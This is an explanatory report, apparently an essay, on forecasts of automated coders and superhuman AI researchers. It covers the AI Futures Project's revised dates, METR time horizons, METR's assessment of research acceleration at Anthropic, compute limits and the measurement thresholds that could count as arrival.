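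The METR researcher behind the alternative suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor. METR left accelerating forecasts out of its original paper for a similar reason. A forecaster would have to decide, mostly from prior beliefs, whether each doubling is 10% or 20% faster than the last.

### How the project's forecasts moved

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the forecasts moved later and then earlier. The milestone being forecast changed twice in that period, so the dates are not directly comparable.

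| Date of forecast | Forecast | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: overall medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) | Starting point |
| Later in 2025 | Superhuman coder: November 2029 in the simpler model, previously August 2027 | Corrected code and assumptions |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: early 2030s | New model, mainly smaller assumed research speed-ups |
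| August 2026 | Automated coder: medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | New measure of progress, new data and a narrower question |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | New data on the speed of progress |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. It attributes much of the delay to lower estimates of how far AI will speed up research before that point. The later date can't be due to a higher threshold, because the milestone had become slightly easier to reach. An automated coder only has to be good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

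News did play some part. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Many press reports presented the new date as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* records the project's objection that it had never been confident of that year. The project had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its medians were later.

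By August 2026 the forecasters trusted the time horizon somewhat less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about the shrinking doublings. They now prefer to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

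Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Shrinking doublings matter much less here because the threshold is so close. Making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before would bring the date forward by only three months.

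Uplift is easier than the time horizon to connect to the milestone, but much harder to measure. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that its participants made those figures too low. With Kokotajlo's other two values, the automated coder arrives in September 2027 if uplift is 4 and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant bias would affect the estimated growth rate of uplift less than its estimated level.

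The project also fitted a third trend, the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave him almost the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

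Their final forecasts, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval that ran to 2070. The update clarified that all these dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some of the forecasters had not assumed this before, so the new assumption may account for part of any change from the earlier forecasts.

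### Grading reality against the scenario

Kokotajlo also uses *AI 2027* as a forecasting method. He compares its predictions with what has happened, estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and stretches or shrinks the remaining schedule to match. In its first grading, published in February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, its estimate was 70 to 90%. The project calculated that at a 75% pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier as a result.

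The grading is useful because the forecasters wrote down their predictions in advance. However, the overall pace is an average of very different things, including benchmark scores, revenue and public interest in AI, and it changes depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. In the first grading, AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of the predicted level. It was still well behind the other measures in August, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the effect at the scenario's starting point. A forecast for an automated coder should probably give more weight to AI's effect on research speed than to public interest.

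Three months later, this lagging measure appeared to be ahead of the scenario. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Its own model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most aggressive.

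### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The new date is for a harder milestone than the automated coder, so a change of threshold can't explain why it is earlier.

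The METR report was the largest single reason for the change. The forecasters extended several trends using the new information:

- Research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, reaches the required level in July or September 2027 if it keeps improving at its recent rate.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
- Self-reported increases in the productivity of research staff give mid-2028.

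None of these three trends includes further acceleration from automated research, and the research-taste trend is a straight line. Much of the November forecast therefore holds even if doublings do not get shorter. It depends more on whether the recent rate is real and will last, and on how much AI must still improve before it can replace the researchers.

The full model gave a much earlier median of February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The median moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because a typical simulation that matched only the November figure was speeding up more sharply. Filtering simulations this way is reasonable if the model is basically right, but the outcomes they selected had a very low probability in the model, and such a large miss could also mean that its structure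 is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss and reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence for the factor of 1.7 is also thin. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR called the 80% share a guess and that the public version of its report leaves out specific evidence about the causes of the speed-up. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

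## What is driving the rate, and whether it will last

The speed-up behind the November forecasts could last for years or end within months, depending on its cause. Suppose a company's best score used to rise by 10 points a year but rose by 20 last year, and the threshold is 60 points away. The forecast depends on what caused the extra 10 points.

| Cause of the extra 10 points | Next year's gain | Time to gain 60 points |
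|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power are growing faster and will keep doing so | 20 | 3 years |
| They are growing faster, but only for one more year | 20 | 5 years |
| A new method gave a one-off boost | 10 | 6 years |
| AI is speeding up research, and the rate doubles every year | 40 | 1 year 3 months |

Every row has the same past scores. A company that fell behind and then copied its rivals would also follow the row for a new method, because it can't keep catching up once it has matched them.

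### The jump at Mythos Preview

This problem arose with Anthropic's scores in spring 2026. The company had fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the line, or less than a month ahead.

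Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, since one model is little evidence of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch AI's index and may just have been catching up. Or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. In that case Anthropic had brought forward future progress, and couldn't do so again every few months. Finally, AI may have started to speed up Anthropic's research.

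Model size best explains Opus 4.7's result. If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, the cheaper Opus models should have benefited too, yet Opus 4.7 was close to the earlier trend line. But it came out so soon after Mythos Preview that its developers can't have had much help from that model. Together, the two models' results were a reason to expect a one-time jump, though not a strong one.

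According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that reading is still defensible if you look only at released models. The case against it rests on models that Anthropic has not released.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent just over eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also had scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic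 using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off step, those models should have shown a return to the old pace.

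Progress that would have taken four years at the old rate takes 2.1 years at 1.9 times that rate, and between 1.4 and 2.7 years across the interval. But the interval doesn't cover every choice METR could have made in the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1 times the old rate, the same progress still takes more than three and a half years.

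The result also depends on the rate of progress before October 2025. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, even though the recent scores are the same.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The gap would also appear if Anthropic had been catching up. For forecasting the first AGI, progress across the whole field matters more than progress at one company, so 1.4 may be the better figure.

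Catching up can't explain everything, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the three unreleased models are better than any released model. A company that has overtaken the released models has fewer rivals to copy. But other companies have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead Anthropic is.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a benchmark can check the answer, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at vaguer work.

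### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate but have to trust METR on most of the reasoning about causes.

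Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

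There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it did use the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. Zvi also notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed.

The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low,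 but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also thinks the public document understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

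### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.72 and everything else for 0.18. Without AI's help, Anthropic would therefore be progressing at about 1.18 times its old rate. The table repeats this calculation for METR's wider range and for a smaller AI share.

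| Current rate compared with the old one | Rate without AI, if AI's share is 80% | Rate without AI, if AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

These calculations assume that the effects of the causes are added together. If they multiply instead, 20% of the 1.9-fold speed-up is a factor of 1.9^0.2, or 1.14, and AI supplies the remaining factor of 1.67. For a speed-up of this size, adding or multiplying makes little difference.

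The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since the trend steepened. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI's contribution grew over the year as that of the other causes shrank, and the steeper trend did not have a single cause that began in October 2025.

METR reached its guess partly by ruling out alternatives. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, which is part of the reason its models improve, but growth at the same pace as before can only explain the old rate of improvement. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these can't explain why it has lasted.

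That last step is less well supported than the exclusion of training compute. Several breakthroughs in a row could produce a lasting speed-up, and the public can't see how METR ruled this out.

The direct evidence that AI is helping is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

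Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though its *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Even so, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

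### Researchers also need computers for experiments

Software progress takes ideas and experiments. Researchers who have no computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and idle computers discover nothing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

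Labour includes work by people and AI. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments rather than for the final training of a model. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress, while doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

| Labour multiplied by | Speed of software progress, same research compute | Speed if research compute rises by the same factor |
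|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 12 |

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute, because each extra experiment is worth more. When he allows for this, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%. The formula gives a roughly similar result: if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the speed-up, measured in doublings, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict him, since his argument concerns compute for experiments.

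His explanation also requires a smaller increase in researchers' productivity. Suppose half of Anthropic's old rate of progress came from better software and half from growth in training compute, and that this growth has not changed. For overall progress to be 1.9 times the old rate, software progress has to be 2.8 times as fast. That requires labour to be 6.5 times as productive if research compute has stayed on its old trend, but only 2.8 times if research compute has grown in step with labour. The lower number is much closer to Kwa's figure.

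Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a reason to prefer the smaller number. It defines a fourfold gain as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. Anthropic's staff had reported an average gain of that size, but Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that they had achieved it. The models have improved since then, but a 6.5-fold gain would be even larger.

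Counting the compute as a separate cause is debatable, because by Tadepalli's own account Anthropic bought it in response to AI's help. Without AI, Anthropic might have bought much less. One could then say that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, partly by making research faster and partly by making experiments a better investment.

For a forecast, the limits on research compute matter more. Better models can supply extra labour as soon as they finish training, but extra experiments need chips, electricity and money. If nearly half of the speed-up depends on these, it can't continue for long without more of them, however much the models improve. Tadepalli also concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute.

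### What a self-sustaining loop requires

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. If it doubles the speed of research and its contribution then stays constant, progress continues at the faster rate but doesn't accelerate further. For the rate to keep rising, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort by more than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement.

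Consider the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power buys. The time needed to double it changes from one doubling to the next:

next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research effort)

Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour available for research, but the next doubling takes 60% more research effort than the last. If research compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives only a 1.46-fold increase in research effort. The next doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 1.46 = 1.09 times as long, so progress slows even though AI is helping more and more. If the company also doubles its research compute each time, research effort doubles, and each doubling of efficiency takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long as the one before.

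In this example, the loop works only while somebody keeps buying computers. AI companies can pay for them with revenue from better models, so there may be a wider loop that includes money, chip factories and power stations. That loop would be slower because building a factory takes years.

The work left to people can also limit the speed-up. If AI does 80% of a project almost instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the project goes at most five times as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times, and it disappears when AI can do everything. A moderate speed-up could therefore become a very large one as AI takes over the last tasks, unless compute limits it first. According to METR, AI at Anthropic in October still mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw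 "signs of life".

The public version of METR's assessment contains little about how fast difficulty grows, which determines whether the loop sustains itself. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, research compute or data over the next twelve months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, which is the kind of increase that a loop needs, but this figure comes from the polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

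The rise in the rate from 1 to about 1.9 is compatible both with AI help that has plateaued and with AI help that will double the rate again next year. Measurements over the next few model generations should distinguish these possibilities better than further analysis of the past year. If the AECI keeps rising at its new pace while AI does a growing share of the research, the research is getting harder about as fast as the effort going into it is growing.

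### Causes that run out

Some causes of recent progress can't continue at the same strength. Epoch AI linked the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, a technique that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Developers at first used very little of their computing power for this. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute. A developer that raises its share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50, even if total compute stays the same. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total compute.

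METR's results are evidence against such a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026. But the original boost may have faded and been replaced by help from AI, which would fit METR's view that the causes of the acceleration changed over the year.

Total compute also faces a limit, because spending on AI can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Suppose that spending is 0.5% of world output in late 2026 and that its share doubles every year. It would reach 8% in late 2030 and 100% in the middle of 2034. Even 8% would be extraordinary unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster. We should therefore expect computing power to grow more slowly from around 2030, even if nothing goes wrong with the technology. Cheaper and better chips would make the slowdown milder, and shortages of electricity or chip factories could make it start sooner.

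The effect on a forecast depends on how far away the threshold is when the slowdown begins. The slowdown would not affect when the time horizon reaches one working month, since even METR's slowest doubling time puts that milestone in February 2028. It would delay a horizon of ten working years, because at 196.5 days per doubling the horizon would be about 11 working months at the start of 2030, with three and a half doublings still to go. The table shows when it would reach ten years.

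| What happens from 2030 | Horizon reaches ten working years |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Late 2031 |
| Compute grows half as fast, and software keeps its pace | Mid-2032 |
| Compute and software both advance half as fast | Late 2033 |

The middle row assumes that compute and software each supplied half of the earlier growth. The bottom row is more likely if software progress depends heavily on experiments, as Greenblatt's formula implies. With a doubling time of 131 days instead, the horizon would reach about ten working years at the start of 2030, so the slowdown would hardly matter. Someone who expects fast progress can therefore agree that inputs will hit a limit around 2030 without changing their forecast.

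### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Developers and governments can also slow AI down on purpose, and most of the forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, assume they won't.

Anthropic has already departed from that assumption a little. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic pushed the start back at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. But it accepts that something probably moved, because in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month.

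A single delay of six weeks is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these forecasts. Rules that apply to every new model could matter more. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. It wants the United States Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, but he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

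METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a wait for new models would slow progress. Suppose that AI's contribution to Anthropic's rate rose steadily from zero in October 2025 to 0.72 a year later, or by 0.06 a month. Researchers who had to wait two or three months for each new model would have been using AI help that was two or three months out of date, and the rate in October 2026 would have been between 1.72 and 1.78 instead of 1.9. A 14-day wait would have lowered it by only about 0.03. The loss would be larger if each model's help in building the next one compounds, and it would grow as AI took over more of the research.

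To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into one that allows for it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a slowdown is. Suppose they give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. The 30% is a judgement about how companies and governments will behave, and faster progress may make them more willing to act.

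## What level of performance counts as arrival

A forecaster who knew the exact future course of AI progress, including any slowdown, could say when the time horizon would reach a month, a year or a decade. To say when AGI will arrive, they would also need to know what time horizon an AGI would have. Nobody has tested an AGI, so nobody knows what it would score on this or any other scale.

Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds. METR's original forecast was for a 50% horizon of one working month. *AI 2027* set the threshold for a superhuman coder at an 80% horizon of 1.5 months in one case and ten years in another, and the AI Futures Project has linked its automated coder to a horizon of about 125 years. The table shows when the horizon would reach various lengths if it was 16 hours at the start of May 2026 and doubles every four months. The last column starts from 4 hours instead,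 the 80% horizon that Ramez Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, a working month | 3.4 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | 7.0 | August 2028 | April 2029 |
| 6,000 hours, three working years | 8.6 | March 2029 | November 2029 |
| 20,000 hours, ten working years | 10.3 | October 2029 | June 2030 |
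| 250,000 hours, 125 working years | 13.9 | December 2030 | August 2031 |

Requiring 80% success shortens the current time horizon from 16 hours to 4. That is two doublings, which add eight months to every date at four months each. At the same rate, raising the threshold 1,500-fold, from one working month to 125 working years, delays arrival by only three and a half years. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, the delay would be almost six years. If an AGI's horizon is infinite, an exponential trend never reaches it.

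The choice of threshold can change the estimated date more than a fairly large error about the trend does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, which was 24 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's forecast was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress. At that rate, choosing three working years instead of one working month as the threshold moves the date 21 months later.

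The table's assumptions have held up so far. They give a horizon of 32 hours for the start of September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Faisal also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the update, slightly shorter than the table's four months.

### What an AI with a long horizon could do

An AI with a three-year time horizon could not necessarily be left alone with a project for three years. A main contributor to METR's original paper makes this point in a note on the limits of time horizons, explaining that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that the AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any. METR can't tell which from its data, because none of its tasks include repeated human feedback.

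The case for a low threshold is that people already divide long projects into short pieces. A company doesn't need an AI with a one-year horizon for a one-year project if it can divide the work into twelve monthly pieces. But somebody has to divide the work sensibly, and the pieces have to succeed. If a project needs all twelve and nobody checks them along the way, its chance of success depends heavily on how reliable the AI is:

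| Success rate on each piece | Chance that all twelve succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 98% | 78% |

Checking each piece and repeating the failures would greatly improve these odds, so the threshold also depends on how easily people can check the work. Suppose a job takes an engineer 16 hours, and an AI succeeds at it half the time. If the engineer spends two hours briefing the AI and checking its work, then redoes the job whenever the AI fails, the average is 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours. If briefing and checking takes eight hours, the average is 16 hours and the AI saves no time. With an 80% success rate, the averages fall to 5.2 and 11.2 hours.

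In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% bar. He wrote in May 2026, when many people took Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon as a sign that AI was about to replace them. He pointed out that the model had plenty of room to improve at 80% success and even more at 95%, and that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address reliability.

METR largely agrees, writing in its note that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, and that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix.

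Since METR can't measure a 99% horizon, nobody can say how far AI is from the reliability that such jobs require. But 99% isn't necessarily the right threshold for AGI. People fail at long projects too, and if AGI is defined as matching skilled humans, it shouldn't have to be more reliable than they are. The fairest threshold is probably human reliability on the same tasks, but METR's data on human failures are too weak to determine it.

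### What METR's tasks leave out

Even a reliable AI with a very long horizon might not be an AGI if the tasks used to measure that horizon are too unlike real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He starts with differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A computer scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for value judgements. None of them involves other agents, and few penalize a single mistake or require the model to use a limited resource carefully. The environment mostly changes only when the model acts.

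When METR ranked its tasks by how many features of messy real work they had, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The result is a good reason to distrust the length of the horizon but a weaker one to distrust the trend, because METR found that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones. It also comes from the original study, whose best model had a horizon of only an hour.

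Witkin's second criticism concerns the times recorded for humans. METR recruited its 140 testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid the testers by the hour, which Witkin says gave them a reason to work slowly. But the bonuses he describes rewarded speed. Someone on $75 an hour who spends an extra hour on a four-hour task earns another $75, but could lose a $300 bonus for being the fastest. METR replies that random errors in the human times hardly affect the trend.

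That reply is sound for the doubling time but doesn't help much with the threshold. METR accepts in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. If they are faster by as much as METR's own staff were on code they knew, a month of their work is 5 to 18 months on METR's scale. At four months per doubling, that adds 9 to 17 months to the forecast for a working month.

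The tasks are also mostly software. Marcus notes that the chart can't show whether Mythos Preview could watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and sensibly discuss the plot. METR's note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Making coffee isn't intellectual work, but much office work depends on operating a computer by sight, and METR's horizons for that were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work, its arrival depends on the kinds where models lag. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling.

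Even that assumes other skills improve as fast as software skills. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the chart is unlikely to generalise, because many of the tasks that determine recent horizons are cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. METR's note concedes that developers can turn any task a computer can grade into training material. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do, which it says is hard.

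### Tests of judgement

METR's November update is meant to reduce this problem by adding work that a computer can't grade. Kinniment and colleagues focus on abilities that matter for AI research, and Newsroom America describes two of their tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

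Both tests are closer than METR's coding tasks to what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do. They also show why a working-week horizon can't represent a working week in every kind of research. But they don't provide a new date. A test that every model fails gives no rate of progress, though the first useful design will be better evidence about the trend than all the earlier failures.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from *AI as Normal Technology*, a blog that is sceptical of very fast AI progress, describes a longer test. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing, and six days to produce papers of their own. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agents' papers.

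The rejections are unsurprising, because a model whose horizon is between a day and a week should usually fail at work that takes people months, even if every task is tidy. How the agents failed is more informative. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of poor or artificial data, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of changing direction. These look like failures of judgement rather than stamina. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches.

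### The horizon inside OpenAI and Google

Records of how AI companies' staff use AI avoid some of these problems, because the tasks are real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the work that is hardest to judge. Of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

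The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

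Naam turned the companies' data into time horizons. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to account for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks, or by broken tools. Naam says the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

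He then compares these horizons with estimates based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about five points per doubling. The estimate for OpenAI is about 9 hours, 33 times the real horizon, and the estimate for Google is about 6 hours, 41 times the real one. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

Part of this gap may come from comparing different people. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced OpenAI researcher would take, a task that takes that person 16 minutes could take METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The gap would then be a factor of 2 to 7 instead of 33. Naam mentions this problem but thinks it accounts for at most a factor of ten. Even if the contractors take 18 times as long, the top of METR's range, some gap remains, and the failures in the tests of judgement suggest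 that it does not just reflect whose time is measured.

### Whether growth will absorb the gap

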